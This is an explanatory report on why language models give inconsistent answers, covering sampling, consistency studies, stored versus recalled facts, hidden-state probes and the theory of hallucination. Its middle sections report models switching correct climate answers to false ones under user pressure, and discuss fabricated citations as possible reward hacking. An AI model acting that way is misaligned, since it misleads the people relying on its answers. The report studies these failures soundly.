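# Why language models give both right and wrong answers to the same question

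## What does it mean for a model to answer a question correctly only some of the time?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are built on these models. A person who asks one of them the same question several times may get both right and wrong answers, all in the same assured tone. This behavior matches the way a model produces text much better than it matches the everyday idea of knowing something, since a person who knows the capital of Australia does not sometimes answer Sydney.

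### From a question to a probability

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Software splits the question into tokens, and from these the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A procedure called decoding then uses these probabilities to pick one token and adds it to the end of the text. The model computes new probabilities for the next token, and the cycle repeats until it produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

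An answer is therefore one path through a branching set of possibilities, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the path:

P(t₁, …, tₙ | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model is asked in 2026 when England last won a major football trophy. The right answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. With invented numbers, the model starts its answer with "The women's team" with probability 0.7 and with "England" with probability 0.3. After "The women's team", it gives the year 2025 a probability of 0.8. After "England", it gives 2025 a probability of only 0.3, because 1966, the year the men's team won, is now also a likely answer. The model's chance of answering correctly is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65.

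The probabilities of all the paths that end in a correct answer add up to a single number, p, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The value of p depends on the question, the model, the model's settings and the rest of the text that the model is continuing.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before decoding draws a token, making unlikely tokens less or more likely to be chosen. Greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, always takes the most probable next token. This leaves only one path, so p should be either 0 or 1, meaning the model is either always wrong or always right. In practice, greedy decoding does not reliably remove the variation. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of how frontier models analyse customer comments, cites earlier experiments in which outputs differed between repeated requests even under greedy decoding.

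The probabilities come from training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. Developers usually follow this with preference training, which adjusts the model towards answers that human raters, or a model of those raters, score higher. They also train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before the final answer, so a reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before giving a one-word answer.

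### Four kinds of inconsistency

People call a model inconsistent on several different grounds, and evidence about one carries over poorly to the others.

The simplest case is when someone submits the same question again in a new conversation. Because the text is the same, p is also the same, as long as the model and its settings haven't changed. The answers differ because decoding selected different tokens.

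A reworded question is a different text, so it gives the model different probabilities from the first token on and has its own p. Translation is an extreme form of rewording, and University College London and UNESCO tested it in a study of what models report about climate change. According to the Russian-language article *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), the study used twelve languages besides English, and the same model gave different answers to almost half of the questions depending on the language. Some of that is probably ordinary variation between runs. To find out how much, one would have to compare it with how often answers change when the language stays the same.

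Answers can also change during a conversation, because the model continues a text that includes everything said so far. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* reports that when users in the same study disputed 15 models' correct answers on climate science, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. In eight out of ten cases where a model switched to a wrong answer, it did so after the first mild objection. Chance may play a part in these switches, but the user is clearly pushing the model away from the correct answer.

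Finally, a model may make a claim and then reject it when asked to check it. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures this as the agreement between a model as generator and the same model as evaluator. To test whether the disagreements were random, the study repeated 200 test cases five times each with identical prompts and counted how often a run gave the most common verdict for its case. The average was 0.96 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.90 for GPT-5 and 0.83 for Mistral Large. Each figure rests on fewer than twenty cases, too few to rank the models reliably. But the verdicts mostly recurred, so a model can contradict itself in the same way each time it is tested.

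### What repetition can and cannot reveal

For identical questions, p allows some exact arithmetic. A single try fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time (p = 0.1) has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of getting it right at least once in 20 independent tries (k = 20). One user can therefore show that the model "can" answer the question, while another who asked once and got a wrong answer has good reason to believe that it can't. The occasional correct answer is most useful when something can identify it, as a test suite does for computer code, but someone with a factual question usually has no such check.

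In *SWE-InfraBench* (2026), a set of programming tasks on cloud infrastructure, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, solved 47% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. If all the tasks had the same p, it would be about 0.12. But a model that always solved 47% of the tasks and never solved the rest would get the same score. Telling these two cases apart requires the results of repeated attempts at each task. The benchmark uses such results to measure consistency, which it defines as one minus the gap between the best and worst attempts at a task, averaged over all tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less consistent than Claude 3.7 Sonnet by this measure, so p was between 0 and 1 for at least some of its tasks.

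### 719 hypotheses, ten times each

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) kept such a record for ChatGPT in *Unstable Intelligence*, a paper in *Rutgers Business Review*. They took 719 hypotheses from 127 open-access articles published since 2021 in nine marketing and management journals. Each hypothesis stated a causal relationship that the article tested. ChatGPT had to judge the hypothesis true or false, and a judgement counted as correct if it matched the article's finding. The researchers gave every hypothesis to GPT-3.5 ten times in the same words in mid-2024, and did the same with GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

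Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 80%. The later figure is an average over questions with different values of p, since the actual results look nothing like what a p of 0.8 for every question would produce. With that p, all ten answers would be right for only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the hypotheses, and practically none would get ten wrong answers.

| Result over ten identical prompts | Expected if every p = 0.8 | ChatGPT, 2024 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
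| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right all ten times | 11% | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | 89% | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| Never right | about 0% | 13.9% | 13.9% |

In 2025, ChatGPT gave a mix of right and wrong answers on about 95 of the 719 hypotheses. The averages imply that only a little over half of its answers on those hypotheses were correct, and SciTechDaily quotes Cicek as recalling "several cases where there were five true, five false". SciTechDaily also reported that ChatGPT was consistent in only about 73% of cases, but that is the share of hypotheses it got right all ten times. The paper's figure for consistency is 86.8%, which also counts those it got wrong all ten times.

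Most of the errors were not of the wavering sort at all. In 2025 about 20 answers in every 100 were wrong, and nearly 14 of those 20 came from hypotheses that ChatGPT misjudged in every single run. The year before, it was 14 out of between 23 and 24. From one model to the next the unstable part shrank and the stubborn part stayed where it was. (Ten runs are not many, though. A question with p = 0.05 would still come out wrong all ten times in about 60% of such trials, so some of the "never right" hypotheses may have had a small chance of a correct answer.)

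ChatGPT's overall accuracy of 80% is less impressive than it seems. On hypotheses that the research had not supported, it was right only 13.6% of the time in 2024 and 16.4% in 2025. This implies that at least 76% of the hypotheses in the sample did have support, so a program that answered "true" every time would have scored at least 76%, and ChatGPT beat that by four points at most. Cicek and colleagues correct for guessing and report an effective accuracy of 60%, but they use a coin toss as the baseline, which is generous to ChatGPT when one of the two answers is right so much more often.

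They interpret the low figure as a predisposition to confirm whatever statement the user presents. They may be right, but journals mostly publish hypotheses that were supported, so "true" is also the sensible guess for anyone who knows only that. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. ChatGPT did best on mediation hypotheses (A affects C through B), with 9.3 right answers out of ten, and worst on moderation hypotheses (the effect of A on C depends on B), with 7.4. They attribute this to weak conditional reasoning, but a model that tends to answer "true" would produce the same ordering if moderation hypotheses fail more often. They also concede that a published result may not be true.

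A steady total score can hide changes in a model's answers to individual questions. In 2025 ChatGPT's accuracy stayed between 78 and 81% on all ten passes through the list, even though it changed its answer on one hypothesis in eight. The same caution applies to *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), which tested models on Scrum, a method of organising software projects. Their total scores varied by only 0.2 to 1.6 points over five runs. The study takes this as a sign of stability, though it notes that a consistent model may still be systematically wrong on particular questions.

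Consistency also varies from question to question in open-ended tasks. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), DeepSeek answered the same 44 questions about one scientific paper eight times. Average similarity scores between pairs of runs ranged only from 0.63 to 0.70, but similarity differed greatly between questions. Answers to descriptive questions, which the model could tie to a passage of the paper, varied less than answers to questions that required an explanation. The scores measure how similar two texts are, and two correct explanations may well differ, so the results are only indirect evidence that correctness varies.

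GPT-5 mini is a small, older model, but newer models also vary when a question calls for judgement. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), models analysed simulated financial data to decide whether returns were predictable. For Opus, Sol and Terra, three runs on identical data all reached the same yes-or-no conclusion in 70 to 85% of cases. For Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, all three runs agreed in 45% of cases when the data contained no effect and 15% when they contained a weak one. Three coin tosses all match 25% of the time, and with only 20 samples in each condition, 15% is hard to distinguish from that rate.

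### The same questions every day for ten weeks

The public uses chatbots under looser conditions, with web search switched on and with models that their makers update. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested five chatbots under these conditions for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026). Its staff asked 22 questions every day for ten weeks, from simple facts to contested matters such as voter identification. They scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber.

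The answers to many of the questions were accurate and reliable, and Full Fact found clear inconsistency in only a handful of cases. The clearest case was the question of when England last won a major football trophy. Several models correctly answered 2025 on some days but said 2022 on others, TRT Haber reports. The women's team won the European Championship in both 2022 and 2025, so 2022 was the correct answer until the summer of 2025. Both years appear in many texts, and a model can give either one.

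Other errors in the benchmark were also outdated answers. On 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken office in July. One of Gemini's mistakes had a different cause. On 4 August it gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had correctly subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from 14,526, the total up to 1 August, but the result still included the arrivals of 1 August.

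Over ten weeks of daily questioning, p can change because a chatbot may find different web pages from one day to the next, or its maker may replace the model. Full Fact's results therefore show what users encounter, while Cicek and colleagues' ten identical prompts come closer to isolating the model's own behavior.

### Candidate causes

Researchers have proposed four main causes for a p that is between 0 and 1, or lower than it should be. The model may lack the fact or fail to retrieve it, and so spread its probability over several plausible guesses. Decoding may sample a wrong token even though the model gave the right one a higher probability. An early error may lead the model to make further false claims that fit what it has already written. Preference training may have moved probability away from accurate answers and towards those that raters liked better.

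## Is the correct answer stored in the model when it answers wrongly?

A single answer is poor evidence of whether a model has stored a fact, since the model may answer correctly by chance or get wrong something it usually gets right. Greedy decoding doesn't solve this problem, because it picks the most probable token at each step. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can therefore produce a wrong answer even when the model gives a correct one a higher total probability. Testing whether a fact is stored takes many samples and more than one phrasing of the question.

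### Encoded facts and known facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates the facts a model has stored from the facts it can produce on request. An empty shelf is a fact the model never stored, and a lost key is a stored fact it fails to retrieve. Outsiders can't inspect the internals of commercial models such as GPT-5, so the paper defines both terms only by how a model behaves.

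The researchers put each question to a model eight times at temperature 1, and a second model marks the responses. The grade of a question is

g = correct responses / (correct + incorrect responses)

A model *encodes* a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of two prompts that resemble the text it learned from. One prompt is a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the answer. The other is the same passage with a question in place of the unfinished sentence. A model *knows* a fact if g is above 0.5 on all four questions asked without the passage. Two are direct questions, which ask for the item that comes second in the original text, and two are reverse questions, which ask for the item that comes first.

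For example, according to the Wikipedia page on the Scottish band Love and Money, three former members of Friends Again formed the band with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The encoding prompt gives the page up to the word "bassist". A direct question asks for the bassist's name, and a reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. Each question has two wordings, one close to the page's and one more conversational.

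A fact that a model encodes but doesn't know is a recall failure. Calderon and colleagues also test whether thinking helps, where "thinking" means any intermediate steps the model writes before its answer. They turn thinking off when they measure encoding, so that the model is less likely to work out a fact it hasn't stored.

Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the facts from Wikipedia and wrote questions about them. It discarded a fact if a web search turned up more than one answer to any of the questions about it. When all four of the strongest models failed a question, the researchers checked the underlying fact by hand. They removed 43 facts this way and tested 13 models on the remaining 2,150.

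| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known either way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

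Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts, and with thinking they still failed to recall 11–12%. Most of the remaining errors were therefore failures of recall. About 87% of the facts that Gemini 3 Pro got wrong both with and without thinking were encoded. GPT-5.2, though newer than GPT-5, did worse at both encoding and recall. All these models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

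The four Gemma models differ mainly in size, from 1 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose because the larger models had encoded more facts that they could fail to recall. The share of encoded facts that the models recalled directly rose with size, from 6% in the 1B model to 24% in the 4B, 37% in the 12B and 47% in the 27B. Recall therefore improved with size in these models, although Calderon and colleagues conclude that scale increases what a model stores but does not necessarily improve its recall.

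### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failed more often for obscure facts than for popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled only 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Earlier researchers mostly took errors about obscure facts as a sign that models had no room to store them. That still seems right for the small Gemma models, which encoded far fewer obscure facts than popular ones.

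The direction of the question also made a significant difference for almost every model in this study, though its wording did not. In 2024 Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't give A when asked about B. GPT-5 showed a mild version, answering direct questions about 82.9% of its encoded facts and reverse questions about 74%.

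Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the link between A and B in both directions but fail to recall it in one of them. When the models could choose from four options, nine of the 13 did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. If the models had only learned the link from A to B, they should have done badly on reverse questions even with options to choose from.

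Multiple choice is a weak test of whether a model has stored a fact, though, because the model can eliminate wrong options. In the Love and Money example, the options for the reverse question include Friends Again, which the question already rules out. Choosing correctly from the remaining three requires much less knowledge than producing the name unaided. The results show that the models have some usable information about the reversed link, but possibly not the whole fact.

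The reversal curse also inflates the reported rate of recall failures. A fact counts as known only if the model answers correctly in both directions, and GPT-5 did so without thinking for about 65% of its encoded facts. For someone who only asks the direct question, which follows the order of the original text, the relevant figure is 82.9%. So roughly half of the encoded facts that GPT-5 fails to recall without thinking are ones it usually gets right when asked the direct question.

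### What thinking recovers

Thinking turned many recall failures into correct answers. In the models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most 20% of those that were not encoded. It also helped most where direct recall was weakest. It narrowed Gemini 3 Pro's recall gap between popular and obscure facts from 21 points to 12.5, and GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two.

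Thinking may help simply by making a model's answers more varied. More variety could raise the number of correct answers in eight attempts from zero to one or two, but not from four to eight. To check this, Calderon and colleagues estimated how many questions a model would get right at least once in eight attempts, how many it would get right almost every time, and how many it would get right at several levels in between. In the reasoning models, thinking raised all of these estimates, so correct answers became more frequent, not just more likely to appear once.

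Gemma 3 has no built-in thinking, and the researchers prompted it to write out its steps. In the three larger Gemma models this produced more questions with at least one correct answer and fewer with consistently correct answers, as one would expect if the steps mostly added variety. The contrast suggests that the training matters, although the two groups of models differ in many other ways. (How the intermediate steps help a model recall a fact is a separate question.)

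### How much the definitions decide

The claim that frontier models have stored nearly everything depends on the encoding prompt, which gives the model a lot of context. The passage in the prompt has a median length of 100 words. For the band Love and Money, it gives the city, the year the band formed and the names of three other members. These details may help the model retrieve a fact it has stored, but they may also narrow the options enough that a guess is likely to be right.

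Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent guessing by leaving the answer out of each passage and instructing Gemini 2.5 Pro to select answers that a reader couldn't guess from it. The smallest Gemma model completed only 14% of the same passages, so the passages don't make the answers obvious. But a large model is better at inference and has also stored more facts, and it can still make some inferences with thinking switched off. Thinking affects encoded and unencoded facts differently, but this doesn't rule out inference either, because a fact that is easy to infer from a passage may also be easy to infer after some thought. One could test this by giving models similar passages about events after their training, where correct completions could only come from inference.

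The two definitions also set different standards. A fact counts as encoded if the model gives a majority of correct answers on either of two prompts, but it counts as known only if the model does so on all four questions. Suppose a model answers each of the six prompts correctly 60% of the time, so context makes no difference. The chance of a majority, at least five correct answers out of eight, is then about 59% for each prompt. The fact would count as encoded 84% of the time (1 − 0.41²) and as known only 12% of the time (0.59⁴). It would usually look like a recall failure even though the model is equally accurate on every prompt.

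The researchers repeated the encoding analysis with other thresholds. Frontier models still encoded nearly all the facts when g had to exceed 0.99, which means that every graded response was correct, and chance can't produce that result. But the standard for knowing a fact is still strict. A model that answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth in four tries out of eight does not count as knowing the fact. "Not known" therefore covers both facts that a model never gets right and facts that it gets right most of the time, and the recall failures in the table include many of the inconsistent answers that this report is about.

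The results also depend on which facts are tested. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to train on it, and they looked for facts that models had probably encoded. A set of facts from local newspapers or technical manuals would surely include more that the models had not encoded.

A later experiment gives their distinction some independent support. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) took questions that two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, had answered wrongly, and supplied the first token of the right answer. It also let the models try each question 16 times with thinking, and treated any correct answer as a sign that the fact was encoded. Supplying the first token led to the right answer on about 60% of the questions that the models also got right at least once with thinking, but on only 27–34% of the others.

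Two very different kinds of help thus tended to rescue the same questions. This could be because the model had stored those facts and merely started its answer wrongly, or because some questions have fewer plausible answers than others. In the second case, a first token would eliminate most of the alternatives, and a model that guesses right 5% of the time would have a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 tries.

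### Looking for the answer inside the model

Researchers who have a copy of the model can examine the computation behind its answers. A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer turns it into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict something from these numbers. The usual kind calculates

probability that the answer is correct = σ(w · h + b)

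where h is the hidden state and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers find the weights w and the constant b by training the probe on answers that they have already labelled right or wrong. The model itself doesn't change.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used probes on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1 and grouped the questions by the pattern of answers. On some questions, a model was mostly right with occasional errors. On others, it kept giving the same wrong answer, alternated between a right and a wrong one, or produced more than ten different answers. For each question, they then selected the answer that the probe scored as most likely to be correct.

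The probe hardly helped where the model was already mostly right. Where the model mostly gave a wrong answer but occasionally the right one, or where two answers competed, the probe raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some cases. Part of that gain is built into the comparison, because choosing the most frequent answer always fails when one wrong answer makes up at least half of the samples, so no other method could do worse. The hidden states evidently contained information about which answer was right that the frequency of the model's answers did not reflect.

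Gekhman and colleagues turned this into a measure of knowledge. For each question they gathered a model's right and wrong answers, formed every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and calculated

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

The score can come from the model's output or from a probe. They use three output scores: the probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the token "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. If the probe ranks the answers better than all three, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

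Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 but only 14% for Llama 3, so the amount of hidden knowledge seems to depend heavily on the model.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. The full correct answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples. The probe still ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones, although it gave "Volvo Buses" only a 0.47 chance of being correct and "Volvo" 0.08. K measures only the order, so a probe can get a perfect score even if it gives every answer less than a 0.5 chance of being correct.

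On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so p is almost certainly below 0.3% for these questions and more sampling would hardly help. When the researchers added the correct answer by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of all questions, which is only about one in six of those with no correct sampled answer. A random ranking would also sometimes put the correct answer first, and would do so quite often if there were only a few wrong answers.

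Letting the probe pick from the sampled answers raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the samples by hand raised it to 32%. A perfect judge would have scored 44.3% on the original samples, so for many questions the model produced the right answer at least once but even the probe failed to pick it.

### What a probe can and cannot establish

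A successful probe shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. Researchers choose the probe's weights using correct labels that the model is not given, and later layers may combine the same numbers differently. To show that the model uses the information, researchers would have to change the hidden state along the direction the probe found and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

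The probe may also have learned something that only correlates with correct answers, such as how common a name is. Orgad and colleagues found that when probes trained on one kind of task were tested on another, they rarely did better than a simple measure based on output probabilities. This is evidence against a general truth signal inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mostly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, and much less whether its answer is true.

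The most detailed criticism comes from Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them invalid, and asked whether each one followed from its premises. It answered "yes" every time. A probe scored a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one 96% of the time. But most of that information was also in the output, where the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked such pairs correctly 89% of the time. The score for "yes" was always higher, but counting the answer as "yes" only when it led by a fixed margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8B model, the probe's advantage over the output scores almost disappeared.

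This explains how a model can be wrong in the same way every time while its output still contains a usable signal. It does not explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because they compared the order of the answers, which stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount. Another finding by Villuri and colleagues casts more doubt on those results. When models had to write out a conclusion, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. However, those models often failed by writing fragments, which is less of a problem with short answers like "BMW". The experiments also used synthetic tasks and models no larger than 8B parameters.

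If a probe detects stored knowledge, it should stop working when that knowledge is removed. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tested this on eight models from five families. The method presents a question with several candidate answers, only one of them correct, and uses the model's hidden states to identify which one it recognises. It found the right answer with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 by chance and 0.28 to 0.40 for facts the models didn't know. Accuracy stayed high when a model concealed an answer it knew, but fell to the level of unknown facts after researchers trained the model further to remove the knowledge. A probe that detected only how plausible an answer was would probably still have worked after that training, so this is the best evidence so far that probes can detect stored facts. However, the model was shown the right answer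 among the candidates, and recognising an answer is easier than producing it from the question alone.

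## When is an inconsistent answer a guess?

A model may retrieve a stored fact in some runs and miss it in others. If it hasn't stored the fact, it can still answer by guessing. If nothing in the model favors one guess over another, its answers should scatter when someone repeats the question.

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A date picked at random would be right once in 365 tries, and three such dates would all differ 99% of the time.

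### Why a model trained on true statements still makes false ones

Kalai and colleagues ask why a model would invent birthdays even if every text it learned from were true. Their theorem is about base models. A base model must give true statements more probability than false ones to predict true texts well, so it implicitly sorts statements into valid and invalid.

The theorem turns this into a yes-or-no test. Half of the test consists of true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution. The other half consists of plausible false statements, all equally likely. The model counts as calling a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. If |V| is the number of valid ones, then

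error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution. It is small when the model is well calibrated in this limited sense.

The factor of 2 comes from how the test weights statements. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but a model that classifies it as valid generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. True statements that the model classifies as invalid also lead to errors, because a calibrated model must give the statements below the threshold as much total probability as they have in the training distribution. The true ones can get at most 1/|E| each, so most of that probability goes to false ones.

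Suppose the model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as invalid. Only the true date is misclassified, but it makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. With δ at zero, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

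The number of such facts depends on what the training text leaves out, and Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how much is missing. The share of examples that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next example will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, then roughly 20% of birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays are not in the data, and a calibrated base model should get at least about that share wrong. The birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how many are missing, and the model may well have learned them.

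The full bound subtracts some corrections:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of facts seen once and N is the number of training examples. The corrections other than δ take about 12 percentage points off the 20% with a million examples, and two points off with a hundred million.

### What the theorem leaves out

The bound on birthdays assumes that each question has one correct answer, which is random, unrelated to the other answers, and can be written in only one way. It also assumes that questions are as common in use as they were in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when training data contain falsehoods or facts can be worded in several ways, so these simplifications probably make the bound too low. They also cite an experimental study by Miao and Kearns that they say largely confirms the link between facts seen once, calibration and hallucination.

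The assumption about calibration matters more. Training a base model pushes δ towards zero, but later training may not keep it there, and GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, which is consistent with the theorem because the program's δ is large. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for a general audience, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger result from Xu and colleagues, who proved that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. But they count any mismatch with the correct output as a hallucination, which presumably includes replying "I don't know".

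The definition of hallucination has also changed within this line of research. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala counted any statement absent from the source documents as a hallucination. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated a truth that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 theorem counts plausible falsehoods instead, which is closer to what most people mean by the word.

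Some well-known errors don't come from missing facts. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles tend to appear in many places and few should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Models also miscount letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted either two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide its spelling. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly. A model's answers can therefore vary and all be wrong even when it isn't missing a fact.

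The same goes for many errors of recall. The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested had encoded nearly all the facts, so missing facts caused few of their errors.

### Why models guess instead of admitting ignorance

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability q of being right, its expected score is q points for answering and zero for abstaining, so guessing raises its expected score even when the chance of being right is one in 365.

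Suppose instead that an error costs L points. The expected score for answering is

q − L(1 − q)

which is positive only if q is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of three points, answering pays only above 75% confidence. A model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points and should abstain. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty for the 75% threshold as two points, but its own formula gives three.)

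"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini model answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy and would rank higher on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

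This argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why its answer changes. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each probability matches that answer's chance of being right. If the model always gives the first answer, it scores 0.5 on average. If it draws an answer according to the probabilities, it averages only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Grading by accuracy therefore favors a model that makes the same best guess every time. The more training produces this behavior, the harder it is to recognize guesses by repeating the question.

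The theory is also an argument about incentives, and neither the original paper nor the 2026 version in *Nature* trains models under different grading rules to see whether they guess less. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the theory names two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its reward for answering anyway, but doesn't separate them by experiment. It proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real items with unanswerable questions. The model should be about equally unable to answer both, but an honest response to each would look different. The paper is intended to complement the theory rather than correct it.

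### Using disagreement to detect guesses

Researchers often call this kind of unsupported answer a confabulation. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes such answers as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent when the model is asked the same question repeatedly. This suggests testing for confabulation by asking the question several times and measuring how much the answers disagree.

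The best-known measure is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed into a hallucination detector in *Nature* in 2024. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

semantic entropy = −Σ (share of group) × log₂(share of group)

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia four times and answers "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" and "Sydney". All four answers are worded differently, so entropy based on wording is 2 bits, the maximum for four samples. When the answers are grouped by meaning, the shares are 3/4 and 1/4, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. It would also be 0.81 bits if three answers meant Sydney and one meant Canberra, and it would be zero if all four meant the same city, whether Canberra or Sydney. Entropy measures how much the answers differ, not whether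 they are true.

A cruder version of the idea works quite well on newer models. For Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their theory, four models answered each SimpleQA question twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the first one counted, and otherwise the model abstained. The published scores, with and without a one-point penalty for errors, imply these shares of all questions:

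| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

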